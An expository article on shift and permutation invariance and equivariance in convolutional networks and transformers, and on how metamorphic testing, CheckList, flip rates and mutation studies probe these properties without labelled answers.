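# Translation and Permutation Sensitivity of Convolutional Networks and Transformers as Testable Properties

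## Invariance, equivariance and inductive bias

A convolutional network is a neural network, common in image recognition, that applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input. A transformer is a neural network, first built for text and now also common for images and sound, in which each element of the input receives information from every other through an operation called self-attention. Convolutional networks supposedly give the same answer wherever an object lies in the picture, and self-attention supposedly ignores the order of its inputs. Both claims are partly true of a single layer but can be false of a whole model.

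Invariance and equivariance are easy to test because the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. The tester shifts an image by a few pixels, or puts the words in another order, then runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Software testers call a rule that links the outputs for two related inputs a metamorphic relation. Which relation should hold depends on the layer, the rest of the model and the task.

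### What a convolutional layer computes

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers. The most general way to process the grid is to connect every output unit to every pixel, with a separate weight for each connection. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, point out that such a fully connected layer reuses no weights, so what it learns about one part of the image does not carry over to other parts.

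A convolutional layer has a filter instead, a small grid of weights, say five by five. The layer lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Then the filter moves one pixel along and the calculation repeats with the same weights. For a filter w, a constant b and an image x, the sum at position (i, j) is

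y(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v)

where the sum runs over the cells (u, v) of the filter. The weights carry no index i or j, and everything about shifts starts from that. The grid of results is a feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembles the pattern in the filter: an edge, a corner, later on an ear.

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes an early example of weight sharing. The input plane measured 28 by 28 and the filters 5 by 5, so each filter fit in 24 by 24 positions. Each feature map in the first layer therefore had 576 units, which all shared the same 26 weights, 25 for the filter and one for the bias. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters.

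Stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. At stride 2 the filter skips every other position, so the feature map is half as wide and half as high as at stride 1. Pooling replaces each small block of a feature map with the block's average or maximum. In the 1989 network, a layer after the first set of feature maps averaged non-overlapping two-by-two blocks, reducing each map from 24 by 24 to 12 by 12. Le Cun and colleagues reasoned that higher-level features need less exact locations, so some loss of precision would even help. Global pooling reduces a whole feature map to one number. Stride and pooling save computation and widen the area of the image that each later unit covers. They also discard positions, which affects how the network responds to small shifts.

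### Tokens and self-attention

A program called a tokeniser first splits a language model's input into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a shared list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The model then replaces each token with a vector, which was 512 numbers long in that paper. In a vision transformer, the version for images, the tokens are usually square patches of the picture.

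Self-attention computes a new vector for each token as a weighted average over all the tokens, the token itself included. Three learned linear maps first turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value, which are vectors as well. To update token i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j, divides it by the square root of the key's length, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. With a(i, j) for the weights and v(j) for the values, the new vector is

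h(i) = Σ a(i, j) · v(j)

Suppose the sentence "dog bites man" has one token per word, and the attention weights for "bites" are 0.3 on "dog", 0.5 on "bites" and 0.2 on "man". The new vector for "bites" is 0.3 times the value of "dog", plus 0.5 times its own value, plus 0.2 times the value of "man". The weights depend on what the vectors contain, and this plain form of the calculation doesn't use a token's position in the sentence.

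A transformer runs several such calculations in parallel (eight in the original model), then applies a small network to each token separately, using the same weights every time. Vaswani and colleagues note that this last step amounts to convolution with a filter one token wide, so the two architectures are more alike than people often assume.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write f for a layer or a model, x for its input and T for a transformation of the input, such as a shift three pixels to the right. Then f is invariant to T if the output stays the same:

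f(Tx) = f(x)

It is equivariant to T if the output changes in step with the input:

f(Tx) = T'f(x)

Here T' is the transformation of the output that corresponds to T. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) treats invariance as the special case of equivariance in which T' leaves the output unchanged.

An image classifier returns one label for a whole photograph, so if the cat in a photograph moves three pixels to the right, the label should still be "cat". This property is called invariance. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so the region it labels "cat" should move three pixels to the right along with the cat, which is called equivariance. If the region stayed in place, the segmentation would be wrong.

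A model that counts the cities in the list "Paris, Oslo, Lima" should be invariant to their order, since there are three cities in any order. A model that names each city's continent should reorder its answers in the same way as the cities, from "Europe, Europe, South America" to "South America, Europe, Europe" when Lima is moved to the front. In most text, however, order affects meaning. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens but report different events, so a model that gives the same answer to "who was bitten?" for both gets at least one wrong.

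The transformation of the output has its own symbol, T', because the output can differ from the input in size or kind. After a layer with stride 2, a two-pixel shift in the image corresponds to a one-cell shift in the feature map, while a one-pixel shift has no exact counterpart.

A designer can get invariance from equivariant layers. Azulay and Weiss (2018) observe in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that if a feature map moves with the image, its average over all positions stays the same. Global pooling at the end of an image classifier relies on this. It works only if every layer before the pooling is equivariant to the shift and the shift pushes nothing relevant out of the frame.

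The literature does not consistently distinguish invariance from equivariance. Le Cun and colleagues credited their network with "a certain level of shift invariance" but explained, in the same sentence, that shifting the input shifts the feature map, which is equivariance. Battaglia and colleagues also list spatial translation as an "invariance" of convolutional layers. For text, *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) describes a transformer without position information as "entirely invariant to sequence ordering", although reordering the tokens reorders their output vectors in the same way. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) is more careful and pairs convolution with equivariance over space, and attention with equivariance over permutations (reorderings). This imprecision does little harm in a paper's introduction, but a tester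 who expects an unchanged feature map will report a fault in a layer that works correctly.

### Inductive bias and its sources

Suppose a training set contains cats, all in the left half of the frame, and dogs, all in the right half. A rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on its position both fit every example, so the examples alone don't determine whether the model learns one rule, the other, or a mixture. Inductive bias is whatever in a model's architecture or training favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

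The notion of inductive bias goes back to Tom Mitchell, who defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest of several equally good solutions. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) also follows Mitchell, and formally defines an inductive bias as a minimal set of assumptions B such that the algorithm's prediction follows deductively from B, the training data and a new input. In the example of the cats and dogs, B would include "position does not matter" for a learner that classifies by shape.

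An inductive bias need not be a defect. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* draws on the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, and concludes that any generalisation requires some inductive bias. However, Battaglia and colleagues warn that a mismatched bias hurts performance by imposing constraints that are too strong.

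*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) attributes inductive bias to the architecture, the training algorithm and manipulations of the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists four components: architecture, training data, loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and optimisation. The loss function and optimisation together make up the learning procedure, so the two lists nearly agree.

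Battaglia and colleagues identify two inductive biases in a convolutional layer: locality, since each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, and reuse of the same rule at every position. Both are hard constraints that training the layer cannot remove. For example, a filter that detects edges on the left of an image also detects them on the right. Self-attention has no locality bias. Mijangos and colleagues describe its bias as a fully connected graph, in which every token relates to every other.

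Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples while keeping their labels unchanged. Bouchacourt and colleagues describe a standard method for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It crops a region of random size and position, covering between 8 and 100 per cent of the picture, and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. Over many rounds of training, the network is trained on the same object at many positions and sizes. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* counts augmentation as an inductive bias because choosing the alterations requires knowing beforehand which ones leave the label correct. Unlike weight sharing, augmentation does not restrict the functions a network can represent. It raises the training loss of solutions that depend on position, but the network can still depend on position for images outside the training set.

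The learning procedure can introduce inductive bias. A common method adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, which favours the solution with smaller weights when two solutions fit equally well. Battaglia and colleagues also count the order of the training examples and the optimisation algorithm as sources of inductive bias. It is hard to predict how such choices affect a network's sensitivity to shifts or word order. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) described the interactions between training method and architecture as poorly understood, and reported that strong claims were possible only for simple cases.

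Sources disagree about what counts as an inductive bias. Battaglia and colleagues define it as a preference "independent of the observed data", which on a strict reading excludes the training images, while *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* includes them. The wider usage suits tests of finished models better, because a tester cannot tell from two matching outputs alone whether the match came from shared weights or from training on many shifted crops.

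### Where the two expectations came from

The goal of building a network that recognises patterns regardless of their position clearly originates in *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), whose subtitle describes pattern recognition "Unaffected by Shift in Position". Fukushima's earlier network, the cognitron, had treated the same pattern at two places as two different patterns. Most optical character readers of the time had a related weakness. They required the position of each character to be normalised first, which was difficult when the image contained noise or distortion.

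The neocognitron alternates two kinds of cells, following Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual cortex. S-cells detect features. They are arranged in planes, and all S-cells in a plane have the same pattern of input connections, shifted from cell to cell, which is effectively a convolution. The learning rule keeps the pattern the same across the plane by strengthening every cell's connections by the same amounts whenever it strengthens those of one cell. Each C-cell receives signals from a small group of S-cells and responds if at least one of them responds strongly. When the input pattern moves a little, a neighbouring S-cell responds instead and the C-cell keeps responding, much as in pooling. Further stages do the same over larger areas, until a single C-cell in each final plane covers the whole input.

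Fukushima's claim about position varies in strength. In the abstract, the final response is "not affected by the pattern's position at all". In the introduction, position has "little affected" the network's response in one passage, and the response of the deepest layer "is not affected" by it in a later one. Fukushima's computer simulation can support the weaker wording, but the stronger wording needs a derivation or a test of every position. Azulay and Weiss quote the stronger wording when they trace the motive behind modern convolutional networks.

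Le Cun and colleagues adopted the alternation of shared-weight layers and averaging layers but trained the network by back-propagation, which adjusts all the weights to reduce the error on labelled examples. They gave two reasons for sharing weights: a feature detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others, and fewer free parameters make correct generalisation more likely. They claimed only "a certain level of invariance to distortions and translations". Each of the ten output units connected to all 192 units of the last averaging layer, with separate weights for separate positions, so the final step did not guarantee that a shifted digit would get the same label. The network seldom received digits with large shifts, because preprocessing had scaled every digit to fit a frame of 16 by 16 pixels.

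Writers tend to drop such qualifications when they repeat a claim. In 2018, Azulay and Weiss wrote that convolutional networks "are commonly assumed to be invariant" to small image transformations, because of either their architecture or data augmentation.

For text, by contrast, insensitivity to order was a by-product that designers had to correct. The recurrent networks that dominated language processing before 2017 processed tokens one at a time, so order was part of the computation. This also made them slow to train, since each step had to wait for the one before. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention. They explain that without recurrence or convolution, the model can use the order of the sequence only if its designers supply information about position. They did so by adding a position encoding, a vector computed from sine and cosine functions of the token's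 index, to each token's own vector before the first layer. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives the same reason in terms of symmetry, explaining that self-attention is permutation-equivariant, so the transformer has no built-in representation of order and needs the encoding. The encoding makes order available to the trained model but does not determine how much the model uses it.

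### Guaranteed, learned or assumed

A network may be called shift-invariant for three different reasons. The property may be guaranteed by design, so that it follows from the arithmetic for any input and any weights, even random ones. It may be learned from data, in which case it may well hold only for patterns that resemble something in the training set, which Azulay and Weiss call partial invariance. Or it may only be assumed, based on a textbook diagram or the behavior of a single layer, without anyone having derived or measured it for the whole model.

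One network can be in all of these positions at once. Image borders aside, it may have a guarantee for shifts by whole multiples of its combined stride, a learned tolerance for shifts present in its training crops, and only a reputation for handling other shifts. Evidence is needed to establish which of these applies to each model and transformation.

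## How a symmetry becomes a test without labelled answers

Testers usually check a program by comparing its output with the right answer. The rule that decides whether an output passes is called a test oracle. Many programs lack a usable one, which software testers call the oracle problem. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, say this is because people write such programs to get answers they don't already have.

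Labelled examples solve only part of this problem for neural networks. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) point out in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* that one wrong classification is not evidence of a bug, because nobody expects an image classifier to be right every time. The error may come from poor training data, an unsuitable architecture, a wrongly learned function or a mistake in the code. Developers tend to blame the data and collect more of it, which doesn't fix mistakes in the code. Labels are also expensive. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that gaining confidence in a language model often requires testing it on millions of inputs, and that human annotators may disagree about what counts as a correct answer.

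T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 as a way to test programs without knowing the correct outputs. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with the sine function. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), a tester can run a sine program on 1 and on π − 1 and compare the results. If the program returns 0.84 for 1 and 0.79 for π − 1, the tester can tell that it contains an error without knowing that 0.84 is the right value.

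Metamorphic testing can only detect errors that break the relation, so a match does not prove that the program is correct. A program that always returns zero satisfies the relation, and so does one that returns half the sine.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) writes a metamorphic relation as an implication, Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ. If the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is equality of the two outputs. Testers compute x₂ from x₁, and call x₁ the source input and x₂ the follow-up input. Invariance and equivariance have this form, with x₂ = Tx₁ as Rᵢ.

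### What a violation means

The relation for the sine is a mathematical identity. Relations for neural networks often have weaker justification, and what a violation means depends on where the relation came from.

An exact relation follows mathematically from the architecture. For example, if a tester reverses the order of the tokens fed to a single self-attention layer with random weights and no position encoding, the output vectors must come out in reverse order and otherwise unchanged, apart from rounding error. A larger difference means that the code has a fault or that the tester has misunderstood the model, perhaps by overlooking a position encoding. The libraries escnn and e3nn, which are used to build networks that are equivariant to rotations and similar transformations, include functions for this kind of check. These functions transform an input, pass it through the layer, and compare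 the result with the transformed output for the original input.

A desired invariance is a relation that the task requires but the architecture does not guarantee. If a classifier's label changes from "cat" to "dog" when the cat moves three pixels to the right, that is a robustness failure, though the code may be correct. Fixing the failure means changing the network's training or design.

A required sensitivity is a case where the output should change, so an unchanged output is a failure. For example, a model fails if it names the same victim for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog."

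Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built similar distinctions into CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. It includes two kinds of test that need no labels. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline, and expects the predicted sentiment to stay the same. In a directional expectation test, the tester expects a change to move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet must not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

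CheckList also includes small sets of labelled examples, and one group of results shows why a tester should look at invariance and sensitivity together. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two transformer language models, on deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. Swapping the two questions should not change the answer, but it changed BERT's prediction in 4.4 per cent of cases and RoBERTa's in 2.2 per cent. On pairs like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which ask different things, BERT was wrong 71.4 per cent of the time and RoBERTa every time. RoBERTa was also wrong on every pair like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", where the order of the names makes no difference. A model that ignored word order would have got these pairs right, so ignoring word order cannot explain both of RoBERTa's failures.

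### From source input to comparison

The tester first chooses source inputs. Any unlabelled input will do, but the results only apply to similar inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used real tweets to test sentiment models that vendors advertised for social media.

Next, the tester chooses the transformation. Even a plain shift of an image requires choosing what fills the gap at the edge. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 1 2 3 4 and the tester shifts it one pixel to the right. In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, which gives 4 1 2 3. In a crop shift, the tester moves the crop window one pixel to the left over a larger image. If the pixel to the left of the window was a 7, the row becomes 7 1 2 3, and the 4 is lost.

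Cyclic shifts suit exact relations because they lose no content and the tester can undo them. If a convolutional layer has stride 1 and also wraps around at the edges, shifting its input must shift the feature map by exactly the same amount. The shifted images can look odd, with a cat's tail at one edge and the rest of the cat at the other. Crop shifts resemble camera movement, so they suit desired invariances. They cannot give an exact relation for a whole image, because the two inputs have different content.

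The tester then checks that the relation still applies to the transformed input. Cho and colleagues discarded test cases that did not meet a relation's conditions, for instance when the relation concerned two interchangeable entities and the text had none.

Both inputs must go through the model under the same conditions. For a language model, these include the prompt, the instructions that accompany the text. Cho and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and transformed only the text, because if both had changed, either could have caused a different answer.

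The test can compare labels, probabilities, internal vectors or generated answers. Labels are the simplest to compare, but a label can change when the probability of "cat" drops only from 0.51 to 0.49. Under CheckList's rule for sentiment models, an invariance test fails only if the prediction changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1, which excludes such small changes. A label can also stay the same when the probability drops from 0.99 to 0.55, a change that can be detected by comparing probabilities directly.

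Whether a relation is valid can depend on whether it compares labels or scores. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reasonable relation for labels, that replacing a word with a synonym that preserves sentiment should not change the predicted sentiment label. The same relation may be wrong for a sentiment score because, as Cho and colleagues note, changing "great" to "superb" may make a film review more positive.

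An embedding is a vector that a model uses to represent an input. Testers can compare embeddings even when the model gives no label, but they have to decide how similar two embeddings must be to pass the test. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (Manino, Rozanova and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual criterion as a similarity score above a threshold that the tester picks using knowledge of the task.

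Generated answers are even harder to compare, because two differently worded sentences can mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues used a second, smaller language model to score the similarity of two answers. They counted answers as equivalent if they scored above 0.8 and as different if they scored below 0.4. They chose both thresholds by inspecting preliminary results, so as to keep 75 per cent of the true failures. Mistakes in the second model's scores can therefore make the test results wrong.

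Exact relations need a tolerance too, though a much smaller one. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the last digits of the sum. Dwarakanath and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.000001 for a simple classifier. For the exact relations of a deep network, they allowed 0.1, which could hide small faults.

### Consistency, worst-case robustness and flip rate

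Suppose a tester applies n transformations to each of m inputs. Write s(i, j) = 1 if the output for input i stays the same under transformation j, and s(i, j) = 0 if it changes. Consistency is the average over everything:

consistency = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i, j)

Worst-case robustness counts an input only if its output survives every transformation in the set, so a product replaces the inner average:

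worst-case robustness = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ s(i, j)

The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes at least once over a set number of reorderings. For the same items and transformations, it is one minus the worst-case robustness:

flip rate = 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ s(i, j)

Trying more transformations can turn a product from 1 to 0 but never back, so as n grows, worst-case robustness can only fall and the flip rate can only rise. If each reordering has an independent 5 per cent chance of changing any given answer, the expected flip rate is 5 per cent after one reordering, 23 per cent after five and 64 per cent after twenty, while consistency stays at about 95 per cent. If instead the same 5 per cent of items flip every time and the rest never do, the flip rate stays at 5 per cent however many reorderings the tester tries. A flip rate is therefore nearly meaningless without the number of reorderings,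 and reporting consistency next to it lets the reader see whether a few fragile items cause most of the changes.

Some authors also require the unchanged answer to be correct and call the result robust accuracy. That version needs labels again.

A single score doesn't show where a network is sensitive to a transformation. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, trained 600 convolutional networks and tested them on rotated, rescaled, brightened and darkened images. To test rotation, they turned each image by 31 angles from −15 to 15 degrees. For every pair of angles, they measured how much the network's confidence, or the activity in one of its last two convolutional layers, differed on average. A grid of these differences can show, for example, whether a network's response changes gradually with the angle or abruptly at one particular angle. Twelve of the networks had almost the same robust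 accuracy, about 66.5 per cent, but visibly different grids.

Liao and colleagues then asked three machine-learning professionals to judge from such grids whether each network was invariant, and trained simple models to reproduce the majority verdict. For rotation on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the best of these models agreed with the experts 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a cut-off on the product formula. The gap was smaller for handwritten digits (88 against 83 per cent). The experts and the trained models both worked from the grids, which partly explains the gain, and the higher agreement doesn't prove that the verdicts predict how a network will behave in use. The twelve networks are stronger evidence that a single number isn't enough.

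### Subtracting the noise

A model may give different outputs for the same input. Language models often pick each token partly at random, and Cho and colleagues note that some can vary even at the setting meant to remove this randomness. Dwarakanath and colleagues found variation in image classifiers too. When they fixed the random seed of their training program, repeated runs gave identical results on an ordinary processor but not on a graphics processor. They could not find the cause and ran all their experiments on ordinary processors.

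If the randomness cannot be switched off, the tester can measure it by rerunning the identical input. The flip rate over these reruns is the noise floor. The number of reruns has to equal the number of reorderings, because each additional rerun gives the answer another chance to change. If each rerun has an independent 3 per cent chance of changing the answer, ten reruns would give a noise floor of 26 per cent.

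In an invented example, a tester runs a language model on 500 multiple-choice questions, then repeats the run twice, once with the options reordered and once with no changes. The tester compares the text of the chosen options, because an option's letter depends on the order. The answer changes for 60 questions (12 per cent) after the reordering and for 15 (3 per cent) on the identical rerun, a difference of 9 percentage points.

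How precise is that figure? Suppose 10 questions changed both times. Then b = 50 changed only after the reordering and c = 5 only on the rerun. With N = 500 questions, the excess and its standard error are

excess = (b − c)/N = 45/500 = 0.09

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √50.95 / 500 ≈ 0.014

An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is the excess plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 6.2 to 11.8 percentage points. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 12 per cent. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. Another reordering might well give a different excess, and the tester would have to try several to find out.

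### Finding seeded bugs in image classifiers

Researchers can check whether metamorphic tests find faults by deliberately adding faults to the code. In mutation testing, a program makes small changes to the code, each producing a faulty version called a mutant, and the researchers count how many mutants their tests detect. Dwarakanath and colleagues did this with two image classifiers. The first classified handwritten digits with a support vector machine, which separates classes by a boundary between the training examples. The second classified CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet, a deep convolutional network.

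One of their relations for the ResNet involves transposing an image, which swaps its rows and columns. If the filter is transposed too, the output of the convolution must be the transpose of the original output. They give a small example:

| | Image | Filter | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 2 3 / 1 1 2 / 2 0 1 | 1 0 / 2 3 | 6 10 / 5 4 |
| Transposed | 1 1 2 / 2 1 0 / 3 2 1 | 1 2 / 0 3 | 6 5 / 10 4 |

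The slashes separate rows. The top left output is 1·1 + 2·0 + 1·2 + 1·3 = 6 in both cases, and the 10 and the 5 swap places. This holds for any image and any filter, so the relation is exact.

Dwarakanath and colleagues tested a looser relation, however. They transposed or rotated all the training and test images, retrained the network from scratch, and compared the test losses. Transposed weights would solve the transposed problem equally well, but training might not find them, so they measured how much the loss varied when the code was correct. The standard deviation across the variants never exceeded 4.8, and they counted a mutant as caught if its standard deviation was above 9. Two other relations needed no retraining. One multiplies all the pixels of a test image by a constant, which must leave the result unchanged because the program rescales every image to a standard mean and spread.

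The tests caught 20 of 28 seeded bugs, or 71 per cent, but this overstates how well the method works. The total includes all 12 bugs in the support vector machine, which were six bugs counted under two settings, and all six made the program read the labels from the wrong column of a file. Counting them once gives 14 of 22, or 64 per cent. The tests caught 8 of the 16 bugs in the ResNet.

The tests caught none of the four mutants that altered the ResNet's architecture. One of them padded the wrong dimension of the data, which gave the network extra parameters. Like the program that returns half the sine, this network is not what the programmer intended but still passes, because it can learn from transposed images about as well as from the originals.

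The relations also differ in how much computing time they need. The study used only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images and still took 392 training runs, or 163 days of computing. The relations that needed no retraining caught only two of the ResNet mutants, but a tester can check them very quickly on a trained model.

### Half a million tests of language models

Cho and colleagues carried out a far larger study on language. They collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 tasks from 44 papers, and ran 36 of these relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models violated the relations 18 per cent of the time on average over 561,267 tests. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80 per cent.

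Some of the relations concern order. Shuffling the sentences of a text, which was supposed to leave the answer unchanged, led to a violation in 14 per cent of tests. In other tests, the models had to name the relation between two entities in a text, and the tester then swapped the entities. Where the relation works both ways, as with siblings, the answer should stay the same, and the models violated this in only 6 per cent of tests. Where it has a direction, as with parent and child, the answer should reverse, and the models violated this required sensitivity in 80 per cent of tests. A model largely insensitive to which entity came first would produce this pattern. Cho and colleagues list the reversal test among those with few false alarms.

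False alarms were common elsewhere. The researchers inspected a sample of violations by hand (they give its size as 937 in one place and 967 in another) and judged about 62 per cent to be real faults. The sample gave equal weight to each combination of model, task and relation, although some relations produced far more violations than others, so the share of real faults among the 18 per cent may not be 62 per cent. The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the text too much or too little. For example, one simulated typing error turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a model's failure to recognise that word is hard to count as a fault.

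Repeating the test does not filter out such cases, because a question garbled by the transformation stays garbled on every run. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 28 per cent failed on all ten runs. Among the violations they had inspected by hand, 21 per cent of real faults failed all ten runs, compared with 46 per cent of false alarms caused by a bad transformation. The reruns also do not provide a noise floor, because they repeated failed pairs rather than comparing outputs from identical inputs.

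The researchers also had labels for the source inputs, so they could check what the metamorphic tests missed. The model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held in about 27 per cent of tests, and the answer was wrong and the relation failed in about 10 per cent, so the tests flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers. In a further 11 per cent, the relation failed although the original answer was right. Checking only that answer against its label would not have revealed these failures.

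The three models are old by 2026 standards, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The share of false alarms is likely to stay relevant for longer, because it depends heavily on the transformations and on how the answers are compared.

### When the relation does not hold

The main objection to metamorphic testing of learned models is that the transformation can change the right answer. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, and moving the crop window far enough can cut a cat out of a photo. A classifier that changes its output in these cases is correct, but the test counts the change as a failure. Tests that require the output to change have the same weakness. "Anna married Ben" and "Ben married Anna" describe the same wedding, so a model that gives the same answer for both is not wrong.

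The objection does not apply to exact relations, because they concern the network's arithmetic rather than what the image shows. A convolutional layer must treat a transposed 6 according to the formula, whatever a human reader would call it. The objection also does not apply to the retraining tests of Dwarakanath and colleagues, who rotated every image and kept its label. An upside-down 6 still counted as a 6 and an upside-down 9 as a 9, so the retrained network had to tell apart the same two shapes as before.

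When testing for a desired invariance, the tester can limit the transformation to small changes that are unlikely to alter the correct label. Rotating a 6 by 15 degrees does not make it a 9, and shifting a photo by a few pixels rarely moves a cat out of the frame. The test then does not cover larger changes, some of which may alter the model's output even though a human would give the same label. For objects near the edge of the frame, the tester also needs to know where the object is, which requires some of the labelling that the method was meant to avoid.

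Another response is to test a weaker property. Manino and colleagues added the same sentence, such as "I watched this movie with my brother," to two film reviews and required only that the review with the higher sentiment score still score higher. The scores themselves could change. Their 10,605 reviews yielded more than 112 million pairs, and no added sentence reversed the order in more than 10 per cent of them.

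A tester can also accept some invalid cases and look only at changes in the failure rate. Terragni recommends running the same tests whenever the model or the prompt changes and watching for drift, since the unavoidable false alarms should affect both versions. This works for most small updates, but it can mislead when one model is much better than the other. For example, if the new version has learned to read an upside-down 6 as a 9, its failure rate goes up even though that reading is correct.

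## Convolution, downsampling and one-pixel shifts

If an image shifts by three pixels, the feature map of a convolutional layer with stride 1 also shifts by exactly three pixels. The proof assumes that the shift is cyclic and that the layer wraps around at the borders, so a filter that reaches past the right edge reads pixels from the left edge. The proof only needs to consider one row of N pixels, because columns work the same way.

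Count positions modulo N, so that position N is position 0 again. A shift T by t pixels to the right gives

(Tx)(i) = x(i − t)

On the original row, the layer computes y(i) = b + Σ w(u) · x(i + u). On the shifted row, it computes

b + Σ w(u) · x(i + u − t) = y(i − t)

which is the original output shifted by t. This works because neither the weights nor the constant depend on i, and because wrapping around guarantees that position i + u − t exists.

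Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, apply the filter 1 0 1 to the row 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 and get 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0. Shifting the row one pixel to the right also shifts the output one pixel to the right, giving 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0.

The nonlinear function after the sum applies the same rule at every position, so its output shifts too, and so does the output of any stack of such layers. Global average pooling then removes the shift:

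(1/N) Σ y(i − t) = (1/N) Σ y(i)

Both sides add up the same N numbers in a different order. Gabot, Lim and colleagues (2025) note in *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* that a global maximum, sum or product also works. A classifier that computes its scores only from the pooled numbers must therefore give the same scores for every cyclic shift of the image.

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) point out in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* that a classifier ending in a fully connected layer, which weights each position separately, lacks this guarantee.

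### How downsampling breaks the relation

Nearly all image classifiers also shrink their feature maps, using strides or pooling. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the effect by max-pooling a row of eight values, which splits the row into four pairs and keeps the larger value of each.

| Shift to the right | Row | Larger value of each pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
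| 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0.5 |

After a one-pixel shift, every pair contains a 1. The output is not a shifted copy of 0 1 0 1, and its average has doubled, so global pooling cannot remove the difference. A two-pixel shift moves the original output by one place and leaves its average unchanged.

Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps to find the cause. The first step takes the maximum of every pair of neighbouring values, including overlapping pairs, which turns the original row into 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. This step has stride 1 and commutes with shifts. The second step, subsampling, keeps every other value, which gives 0 1 0 1 if it starts from the first value and 1 1 1 1 if it starts from the second. The layer always keeps the same positions, so shifting the image by one pixel moves the other set of values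 into them.

Convolution with stride 2 has the same problem, since it is equivalent to convolution with stride 1 followed by subsampling. In Mouton and colleagues' example, keeping every other output gives 0 1 1 0 for the original row and 0 0 2 2 for the shifted one. In two dimensions, a layer with stride 2 keeps one of four possible grids of positions, and a shift changes which values fall on that grid unless it is even both horizontally and vertically.

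### Aliasing and the sampling theorem

Fine detail makes downsampling sensitive to one-pixel shifts. If a row of one-pixel stripes has the values 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0, keeping every other pixel gives either 1 1 1 1 or 0 0 0 0. The stripes become a plain light or plain dark area, and shifting them by one pixel switches between the two. This effect is called aliasing. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) defines it as the overlap of different frequencies after sampling or downsampling, where frequency means how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. Zhang illustrates it with a wheel that seems to spin backwards on film because the camera takes too few frames per turn.

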